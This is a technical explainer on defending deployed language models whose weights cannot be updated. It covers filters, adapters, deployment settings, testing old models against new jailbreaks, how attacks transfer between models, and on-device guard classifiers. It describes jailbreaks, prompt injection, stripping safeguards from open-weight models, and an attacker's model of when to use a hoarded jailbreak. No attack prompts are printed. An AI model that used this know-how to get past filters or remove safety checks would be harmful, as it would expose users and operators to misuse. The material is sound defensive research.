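# Keeping safety behavior current in deployed AI models whose weights cannot be updated

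## What can still be changed once the weights are fixed

A language model's behavior comes almost entirely from its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training. A company can replace the weights of a model on its own servers at any time, but many models now run on phones and laptops, inside apps and appliances, or on the machines of people who have downloaded a public copy. These models often keep their original weights, and therefore their original safety training, for months or years, while people go on finding inputs that defeat it. Anyone who wants to keep such a model safe then has to work on what surrounds the weights: the software that checks inputs and outputs, the instructions that precede the user's text, and small trained additions that load beside the model. Ultimately, they can also decide whether to run the model at all.

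### Weights, refusals and jailbreaks

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that combine them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Ordinary use never changes the weights, so a phone's model has the same weights after answering ten thousand questions as it had when the phone was new. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights. Apple compressed most of them to two bits each and one part of the model to four, so the weights take up around 750 megabytes or a little more.

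A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts ordinary text well, and a model at that stage will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as one for bread. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with exemplary answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains a second model to predict which answers people judge to be better, and adjusts the first model's weights toward answers that score well. Apple put its on-device model through both of these later stages and updated every weight during reinforcement learning. The tendency to refuse is therefore spread across the same weights that produce summaries and email replies, and the model contains no list of forbidden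 topics that an engineer could extend.

The tendencies that safety training instills have gaps. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Prompt injection, a related attack, hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and so makes the model act against its own user or operator. Training can't close every gap because it covers so few of the possible inputs. Apple's 2025 model had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for app developers, lists the context window (the text the model can take into account at once) as 4,096 tokens. That allows roughly $10^{21200}$ different sequences. Almost all of them are gibberish, but any developer will have tested only a tiny fraction of the rest.

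A model's weights are "frozen" if nobody will change them in a given deployment. This fixes the set of inputs that draw harmful output from the bare model more often than some agreed rate. The part of this set that attackers know about can still change, and in practice it only grows, because people publish jailbreaks and nobody can unpublish them. A safety test at launch uses the attacks known at the time, so two years later the identical model can fail far more often against the attacks then in circulation.

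On a server, the developer can retrain on the new attacks and get a new $\theta$, with a different set of weaknesses. With frozen weights, a defender has to change the rest of the calculation, which looks roughly like this:

$$\text{output} = F_{\text{out}}\big(M(s,\, p,\, F_{\text{in}}(x);\ \theta,\, \Delta)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's input and $M$ is the model. The wrapper filters $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are rule lists or classifiers, separate from the model, that check its input and output. The system prompt $s$ is text that the operator (whoever runs the model and controls the software around it) places before the user's input. The learned prefix $p$ is a short block of trained vectors that also goes before the input. The adapter $\Delta$ is a small set of extra trained weights that loads alongside the frozen ones, and LoRA is the common kind.

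Real products combine several of these methods. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection in Google's model for Android phones: safety training in the base weights, safety data in the LoRA block that adapts the model to a particular app, and filters on input and output. Google can retrain the LoRA block or revise the filters without changing the base weights. Apple has had a cruder tool, an "overrides list" to which it could add terms related to newly discovered risks while it addressed those risks in later versions of its models. For example, a slur in a prompt would trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji.

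### Why the weights stay as they are

Sometimes no update reaches the model. A toy or kitchen appliance without a network connection can't receive updates. An app whose maker has gone out of business still has an update channel, but nobody sends updates through it.

In other cases newer weights exist, but the hardware can't run them. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phones on Google's list for Gemini Nano 4 that August, all Pixel 11 models or Samsung's latest foldables, and warned that older phones could miss the newest AI features while still receiving Android updates. A phone can therefore have current security patches and an old model. Apple's devices are also splitting between models. In the developer forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple designer said in June 2026 that all devices had so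 far used the same on-device model, but that from the autumn the most powerful ones would run AFM 3 Core Advanced and the others AFM 3 Core. Apple gives their sizes as 20 billion and 3 billion weights. Both groups got new weights, but a fix for one model no longer necessarily works for the other.

Large models are inconvenient even on devices that can run them. In September 2026, with iOS 27, *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple's AI features needed more storage than before. An app maker that ships its own model has to deliver every replacement over each customer's connection and store it on each customer's device. Google's *Gemini Nano* lists avoiding this work among the advantages of AICore, the Android service that downloads, updates and runs the model for apps.

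Certification can also keep weights fixed. A safety approval for a medical device or an industrial machine may cover only one version of the software, so new weights can mean repeating the tests and paperwork. Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem, because new weights change behavior that people have built on. Apple tells app developers to test their prompts against each new model and, if necessary, to maintain a different prompt for each version. An operator with fifty carefully tuned prompts therefore has a reason unrelated to safety to put off an update.

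The last obstacle is that other people may already have copies of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such a model cannot be recalled after release. Its developer can publish a safer version, but every existing copy will stay the same until its holder chooses to replace it. The developer will also know little about how the old copies are failing. These models run locally and need no internet connection, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes, so the developer can't see what people ask them. Phone makers also give up some of this information to protect privacy. Google's AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request, so Google presumably has to learn about new jailbreaks from researchers,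 its own testing and complaints, whereas the operator of a server could check the logs.

### Four settings

Who runs the model and who controls the software around it determine how much of the formula above a defender can still change. Four settings cover most cases.

In the operating-system setting, the operating system's vendor supplies one model for many apps to share. The vendor can replace the weights, but on its own schedule, and on Apple's devices the owner also has to install the update. Apple's change log for 2026 lists two new on-device models, which arrive with versions 26.4 and 27 of the operating system. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* treats versions 26.0 to 26.3 as running an even older model. Counting Core and Core Advanced separately, at least four different models could be in use on Apple devices by the end of 2026. Android devices also run different versions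 of Gemini Nano, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, and an app has to query the phone to find out which one it has. Since AICore fetches models through a separate companion app, Google can probably replace one without waiting for a full Android release.

Google makes app developers solely responsible for the safety of their app's user experience, yet AICore manages the weights, the LoRA block and the built-in filters. Developers mostly control the prompt, any extra checks in the app's own code, and whether to switch the feature off. Apple advises that a prompt written into the app can change only with the app's next release, while one that the app fetches from a server can change much sooner, with a stored copy for offline use.

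Apple used to let developers train their own adapters, which were about 160 megabytes each and had to be retrained for each model version, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. A June 2026 reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* said that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Developers still have some control over Apple's filters, mostly to loosen them, so an app can be less protected than the phone it runs on. In the 2025 thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a reply from Apple's side said that turning the filters off is appropriate in some cases, but that the model may still refuse. A developer's August 2026 question, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, describes a permissive mode on iOS 27 that works for plain-text answers.

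A bundled model is one that an app or appliance maker builds into its own product. The maker chose the weights and wrote the software around them, so in principle it can change anything, but in practice this depends on whether and how often it can update the product. A note-taking app that updates itself every two weeks can receive a new filter soon after it is written, while a talking doll with no network connection keeps the filter it shipped with. If the model is open-weight, its original developer plays no part in these changes and may not know the product exists.

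Cooperating operators of open-weight models want the safeguards to work. Such an operator might be a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server, or a company that hosts one for customers. It can add filters, rewrite the system prompt, load an adapter or move to a newer model without asking anyone. The weak point is that updates depend on the operator paying attention. No vendor pushes the fix, so someone on staff has to hear about a new jailbreak, find or build a remedy and install it.

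In the remaining case, the weights are the same but the operator wants the safeguards gone. That operator can delete a filter, leave out the system prompt or the adapter, or alter the weights to remove the refusals. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a server's operator wants the safeguards kept or removed. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) describes thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' security controls, with the guardrails removed in hundreds of cases. The same researchers warned that criminals can easily commandeer such machines, so even a well-meaning operator's server can come under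 the control of someone who wants the safeguards gone.

| Setting | Input and output filters | System prompt | Adapter | Weights | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model managed by the operating system | Vendor; app developers can add checks and sometimes loosen the vendor's | App developer in its own app; vendor in its own features | Vendor (on Apple devices, app developers too before version 27) | Vendor, on its own schedule and where the hardware allows | Vendor picks the devices; the app developer can switch off its own feature |
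| Model bundled in an app or appliance | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker, if an update channel exists | Maker for new copies; owner for installed ones |
| Open weights, cooperating operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, who can switch to another release | Operator for its own service; developer for future downloads from its own page |
| Open weights, operator who wants the safeguards gone | That operator | That operator | That operator | That operator | That operator; the developer decides only about future releases |

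Each fix in the table protects only where someone installs it and the attacker cannot remove it. Either condition can fail on its own. An iPhone still on version 26.3 lacks the newer model because its owner hasn't updated. On a hobbyist's laptop, the fix may install correctly, but if the hobbyist is the one seeking harmful output, he can remove it in a minute.

Whether an attacker can remove a fix depends on what the attacker controls. A stranger who hides instructions in an email and a visitor typing into a hospital's chatbot control only the text they write. A phone's owner can type anything into an app, but the filter runs inside a system service, and the owner would have to break the phone's own protections to reach it. Someone who has the weights on their own computer can change any part of the system, including the filter. The same filter may therefore protect well against the stranger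 and the visitor, less well against the phone's owner, and not at all against someone who can delete it.

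## Testing whether a new jailbreak works on an old model

Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually report how well it works on the newest models. An operator with a two-year-old model can learn little from those results. The attack may work better on the old model, whose safety training was weaker, or it may fail because the old model can't follow complicated instructions. Someone has to test the attack on the old model, and the details of the test can change the result a great deal.

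### Which models to test

The tester first needs a list of every model version that people are still using, including each compressed variant. Compression alters most of the weights slightly, so a result from the uncompressed copy on a researcher's server may not hold for the two-bit copy on a phone.

Testing a jailbreak on one version of a model predicts how well it will work on another version more reliably when both come from the same pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretraining runs of a model with 1 billion weights and gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then put 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 resulting models, with 20 answers per prompt, and measured how often each prompt worked. For two models from the same pretraining run, the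 success rates had a correlation of 0.984 after a correction for sampling noise, so nearly the same prompts worked on both. For two models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run and 27% of pairs from different runs.

Testing can therefore wait for a version that the developer made by further training the old weights, but a version from a new pretraining run needs its own full test. Never testing the further-trained versions would be risky, because the best template changed in a third of even the most similar pairs, and a real update changes much more than the order of the training examples.

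### Running the attack

Before trying an attack on the old model, a tester should run it on a model it is reported to defeat. Otherwise a failure may only mean that the tester rebuilt the attack badly. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs, in an average of 28 minutes each. For five of the jailbreaks, they compared a program built only from the paper describing the attack with one built from that paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the gap was 49 percentage points.

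Many jailbreaks are programs that keep rewriting a request until the target model complies. Replaying the published prompts shows whether those exact prompts work on the old model. Running the program directly against the old model is also worthwhile, because an attacker with a copy of the model can do the same.

Testers need to collect several answers to each prompt because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal now may draw a harmful answer a minute later. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, put 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models, took ten answers to each, and had a judge score every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. If a prompt works three times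 in ten, a tester who takes one answer will miss it 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for a tester who takes ten.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for a real weakness. Suppose that an attack fails 100 times in a row. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

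$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 100$ this gives 2.95%, so the true success rate could be about 3% even if all 100 attempts fail. A rate that low still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible true rate | Chance of a success within 50 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
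| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Five prompts with 20 answers each make 100 attempts, but if each prompt either always works or never does, the repeated answers add no information, and the upper limit is 45%, the same as for five attempts. Real prompts fall somewhere between that case and full independence, so the number of different prompts matters as well as the number of answers.

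### Choosing a judge

The test also needs a way to decide which answers count as harmful, and this choice can affect the result more than the choice of model. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine automatic judging methods on 330 hand-labeled answers. The eight existing methods were right on between 29% and 81% of the answers, while the paper's own method was right on 97%. The worst method counted almost any willing reply as a success, whether or not it contained what the attacker had asked for. Two others missed every real success. In *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026), one automatic judge counted 4 harmful answers out of 50 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another counted 25.

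In tests that run for years, using the same judge throughout is more important than finding the best one. A judge on another company's server may change or disappear, but the tester can keep the weights of an open-weight judge frozen. If the tester also saves all the answers, they can rescore the whole series when a much better judge comes along.

### Testing the product as people use it

A model's resistance to a given attack can depend on a system prompt that has nothing to do with safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against seven open-weight models with no special system prompt, then ran the same attacks after giving the models various personalities. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B, an old model from Meta, rose from 2% to 58% when the model was given a personality. Another attack's success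 rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. The same personality could have a large effect on one attack and none on another, so there is no obvious way to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Ordinary role descriptions shared among users had similar effects. Operators should therefore test attacks under every system prompt they use.

Testers should run each attack once on the bare model and once with the wrapper filters on. If the bare model complies but a filter stops the answer, users are safe only as long as the filter is present and up to date. Separate runs also keep testers from crediting the model with a filter's block. When He and Li tried four older attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's filters blocked two of them before they reached the model, so the 0% success rates for those two don't show whether the model itself would have refused.

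When someone who wants the safeguards gone has an open-weight model, only the results of testing the model without filters matter. A phone app developer can often test the model only together with the vendor's filters, and so won't know how much of the protection comes from the model.

Four model versions with three system prompts each, with and without filters, make 24 configurations. With 100 prompts per configuration and ten answers per prompt, testing one new jailbreak takes 24,000 answers. This is feasible for a model with 3 billion weights, especially if the tester runs copies on a server, but it is a good reason to automate the process. The tester can then run a smaller sample on the actual phones to check that the copies behave the same way.

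### Old jailbreaks on new models

Jailbreaks can transfer in two directions. In forward transfer, an attack made for an old model works on a newer one. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine) reported tests, done for the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from China. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on 100% of the requests. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and required only the ability to type a prompt.

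V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test made only of direct requests. The result also means that DeepSeek either didn't train the new model against a publicly known jailbreak or did so without success. Replacing V3.2 with V4-Pro would not have removed this weakness.

*REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding jailbreaks, mentions that attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes. This evidence is weaker than the DeepSeek result because it doesn't include measured rates, but the two are consistent. In both cases, the developer's updates seem to have left some of the underlying weaknesses in place.

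### New jailbreaks on old models

For someone with a frozen model, the more important question is backward transfer, which is whether an attack that researchers developed on this year's models works on one from two years ago. Few studies set out to test this, but some have run new attacks on old models for comparison, and the old models resisted them poorly.

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 of their reconstructed attacks on ten models and scored the results with the same judge. The attacks came from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, all after OpenAI launched GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the ten models. Every attack worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo at least 50% of the time, and the average success rate was 78.8%. On the much newer GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, and six attacks never succeeded.

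He and Li provide an even clearer case, since they developed their attack in 2026 and tested it on several models that were years old. Depending on the variant, the attack succeeded 84–100% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74–96% on Llama-3.1-8B and 98–100% on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model from 2023. They also compared it with four other attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. On one set of 50 harmful requests, the other attacks succeeded 8–42% of the time and the new one 76–100%. An operator who had tested that model with only the other four attacks would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability. The gap was smaller on a second set of requests, where the best of the four succeeded 80% of the time and the new attack 86–91%.

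In both studies, some attacks adapted their prompts to each target model. The results therefore show that new attack methods work on old models, but they are weaker evidence that a finished prompt would work when copied from one model to another. This distinction probably matters little to the operator, since attackers can adapt their prompts too.

Some attacks fail on an old or small model because it isn't capable enough to follow them. Huang and colleagues ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, but small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow the attack's instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. Ciphers probably fail for the same reason, since a model that can't decode the cipher can't answer the question inside it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*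 (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of those jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher.

A short context window can also stop an attack, but this protection may not last. He and Li's original attack begins with about 9,000 tokens of text, more than twice what fits in the 4,096-token window of Apple's on-device model. Vicuna-13B has a window of about the same size, so He and Li cut the text to about 3,000 tokens for that model, and the attack still worked almost every time. A tester who sees the original version fail because it doesn't fit should try a shorter one before recording the model as safe.

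None of these studies tested Apple's on-device model or Google's Gemini Nano, so for phones the case for backward transfer is partly an inference from the results for other old models and from evidence that attacks transfer between large and small models. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and gave them to six small ones with between 125 million and 1 billion weights, collecting up to 35 answers per prompt from each. How well the jailbreaks transferred varied a good deal, but overall they drew a recognizably different share of unsafe answers from the small models than harmless prompts did. Some of the answers the researchers counted as unsafe were hardly useful to an attacker. For example, the smallest model responded to a request about automating hate speech with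 a confused remark about a bot trying to kill it.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports high success rates when an attacker chooses jailbreaks by trying them on a large model and then uses them on a smaller one. In the other direction, jailbreaks chosen on the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 succeeded about 82% of the time on the 27-billion-weight version. These results compare models of different sizes, not ages, but many on-device models are both smaller and older than the models on which people now develop attacks. Such a model would probably not resist most of them, and an operator should assume that it doesn't until a test shows otherwise.

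### Why jailbreaks transfer

Jailbreaks can transfer between separately trained models, which would be hard to explain if each one exploited an accidental gap in one model's safety training. Angell and colleagues propose that models share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways. Prompts with related meanings tend to produce similar lists of numbers in a model's layers, and the same prompts can be close together in two models even if the models use different numbers.

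To measure this agreement, the researchers gave each of their 20 models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the list for the last token about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt they found the 100 others with the closest lists. Linking each prompt to its neighbors gives a network $G$ for one model and $G'$ for another, and the similarity of the two models is the share of links that both networks contain:

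$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

They then checked whether a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted its success on another. They counted a jailbreak as successful if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or more. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar, but it was sometimes good for dissimilar pairs too, so similarity can't fully explain why prediction works.

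Further evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They included some of the imitator's own refusals in the training data so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator were more effective on the original after this training, even though the imitator had never seen how the original responded to a harmful request.

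The study averages the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, so it can't show whether attacks transfer more easily from new models to old ones or from old to new. Its absolute rates could also be too low because its judge is strict. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a judge of the same design caught only 26% of the real successes.

Chang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, although they found different weak spots in models with identical training data. The correlation between separate runs was 0.811, which is high. When they took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run, the prompts succeeded only about 7% less often. The strongest prompts therefore transferred well, even though the single best template usually changed. Operators thus have reason to immediately test any jailbreak with a very high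 success rate on other models, while the effect of a mediocre one is harder to predict.

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into external classifiers. This advice especially suits models whose weights are frozen, because a defender can improve a classifier without changing the model.

### Whether a newer version is safer

Operators who can replace the old model can use the same tests to check whether doing so would help. It often does. In May 2026, He and Li's attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average across three leading commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They told the developers and later tried the same version of the attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it succeeded 36–41% of the time, depending on the requests and the judge. The four older attacks succeeded no more than 3.8% of the time. It isn't clear how much of the improvement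 came from better safety training in general and how much from OpenAI's knowledge of this particular attack.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't always improve from one version to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, with 15,652 attempts on each model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for its successor, Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

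Most of that rise came from attacks that reword a request persuasively in a single attempt, which succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Stronger attacks may explain part of the increase, because Franco used a newer and possibly stronger model to write the ones for Fable 5.1. The models also had different weaknesses. For example, Opus 4.8 was worse than the other two at resisting requests for help with ransomware, while Fable 5.1 was worse on psychological manipulation. An operator whose users are mainly exposed to one type of harm should check that category before switching models, because the model with the lower overall rate could be worse in it.

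The choice of developer can matter more than the release date. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no such jailbreak and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 with their tools. This is compatible with Franco's finding that individual attacks on Fable 5 sometimes succeed, since a jailbreak can work occasionally without being universal. Newer open-weight models weren't always much more resistant to attack either. Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both date from 2025, but in Fang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B had an average attack success rate of 71.4%, almost as high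 as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, while GPT-OSS-120B had 9.1%.

### When attackers use what they have found

All of these tests depend on knowing about the attack, and an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak may keep it secret. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when this would be rational. While the attacker waits, the jailbreak may stop working because the developer improves its filters, somebody else finds and reports it, or it fails on later models. The benefit of waiting is that a later model will be more capable and so more useful for crime.

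Let $\Delta$ be the number of months that the attacker waits. The jailbreak's half-life $h$ is the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and $\tau$ is the time in which AI capabilities double. The post assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of misusing a model, so an attack worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, relative to using the jailbreak immediately, is then

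$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is the value of using it if it does. To find the best delay, take the logarithm of $U$ and set its derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{\ln 2}{h} + \frac{1}{\tau + \Delta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right)$$

The maximum keeps the delay from being negative. The post sets $\tau$ to 4.3 months, the evaluator METR's estimate of how long it took for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is $12/0.693 - 4.3$, or about 13 months. By then it has a 47% chance of working, but a working jailbreak is worth four times as much, so the expected value is 1.9 times that of immediate use. METR's November 2026 estimate was shorter, at 3.6 months, which lengthens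 the best delay to 13.7 months. If the half-life is less than about 3 months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

The model is crude, since nobody has a good estimate of $h$, many attackers don't plan this carefully, and plenty of people publish jailbreaks for fun or reputation. It also assumes that developers fix the weaknesses they learn about, which DeepSeek apparently didn't do. Still, it gives a reason to distrust a clean test result, because the tester could only try attacks that someone had been willing to reveal.

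A frozen model's capabilities don't grow, so the second factor in $U$ stays at 1 and an attacker who cares only about this model gains nothing by waiting. But most serious attackers presumably care more about the newest models and may save a jailbreak for those. The jailbreak then reaches the old model only after they use it and word gets out. A year with few attacks on an old model could therefore mean only that attackers are waiting for a better model to target.

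The half-life changes as well. On a server, the developer can end a jailbreak's usefulness by retraining the model or by improving the software around it. If these happen independently, at rates that correspond to half-lives $h_{\text{weights}}$ and $h_{\text{wrapper}}$, the rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_{\text{weights}}} + \frac{1}{h_{\text{wrapper}}}$$

With frozen weights, the first term on the right is zero, so only changes to the wrapper, here meaning everything around the weights, can shorten $h$. Suppose a phone stays in use for three years after a jailbreak for its model becomes public. If the wrapper never changes, the jailbreak will work for all 36 months. If wrapper updates give the jailbreak a half-life of 12 months, it will work for about 15 months on average, and with a half-life of one month, for about six weeks.

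## Adding filters around the model and keeping them current

The quickest way to block a new jailbreak on a frozen model is usually to train a filter to recognize it, since the operator then doesn't have to retest everything else the model does. But filters also become outdated, because people keep writing attacks that no existing filter was trained on.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Most filters give each input a score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs, so a false negative rate means little unless the tester reports the false positive rate with it.

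### Kinds of filter and what they cost on a phone

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words and patterns, like Apple's overrides list. It needs almost no computing power, and an engineer can add a line within minutes of reading about an attack. But a list catches only the wordings its author thought of. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote text patterns after seeing one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak. The patterns cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect than a trained classifier did on altered versions of those attacks.

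An input classifier is a trained model that reads the prompt and decides whether to let it through. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built one for phones after finding that keyword rules failed to generalize. They adapted ELECTRA, a small language model from 2020, and ran it on three phones, the oldest a Samsung S21. It added 100 to 160 milliseconds per prompt, which most people would hardly notice. Without the filter, three of the seven small open models they tested gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of harmful requests, even with no jailbreak. The filter removed at least 87% of the unsafe answers on average. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, since the judge counted any answer that didn't look like a refusal as unsafe.

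False alarms are a bigger worry. The classifier blocked 2.9% of the harmless prompts in the researchers' own test data. If ordinary prompts are similar, someone who makes 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about every other day.

An output classifier reads the model's answer, where the harmful content eventually has to appear, so it can catch a jailbreak whose prompt looked innocent. But it must either hold back the answer until the model has finished or check the text repeatedly as it appears, and on a phone both options take time and drain the battery. Attackers can also get the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers did this against an earlier pair of input and output filters at Anthropic. The company replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt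 and so is more likely to detect harmful content hidden in a code that the prompt set up.

Disguises make the model's answers less reliable for the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A small on-device model would probably do even worse.

The cheapest classifiers read the model's internal activity. Such a classifier, called a probe, takes as its input the lists of numbers that the model's layers produce for each token. In the simplest kind, the score after token $t$ is

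$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers for that token, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Since the model already calculates $h_t$, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

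Probes suit frozen models well because the same probe keeps working as long as the weights stay the same. New weights would change the numbers in the layers, and the developer would have to fit the probe again. Installing a probe requires access to those layers. Someone who runs an open-weight model has that access, but an app developer who uses the phone's built-in model mostly sends text and gets text back, so Apple or Google would have to install the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, but this should matter less on a phone whose model can read only about 4,000 tokens.

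### Open guard models in 2026

An operator without the data to train a classifier can download a guard model, which is a language model already trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. The table lists some of the main ones. Most of the sizes and years come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The memory column assumes four bits per weight.

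| Guard model | Weights | Year | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 or 8 billion | 2024 | 0.5 or 4 GB |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 2025 | 6 GB |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 2025 | 0.3, 2 or 4 GB |
| NemotronGuard | 8 billion | 2025 | 4 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | 2025 | 10 or 60 GB |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2026 | 0.3 or 4 GB |

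Apple's 2025 on-device model is about 750 megabytes, so only the guards with 0.6 or 1 billion weights are realistic to run alongside a model like it. Speed is another reason to prefer small guards. Those with 1 to 9 billion weights take on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), although a phone's AI chip may do better. Developers are still working on guards of the smallest size. *UniGuard* (October 2026) presents one with 0.6 billion weights and compares it with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3.

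*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, some of them dedicated filters and others general-purpose models instructed to judge whether a text was harmful. On plain harmful requests, the largest Qwen3Guard did best. It caught 94.9% of them, blocked none of the 300 different harmless prompts, and took 0.19 seconds per prompt on a data-center GPU. With so few harmless prompts, the filter's true false positive rate could still be about 1%, which would be far too high for a busy service.

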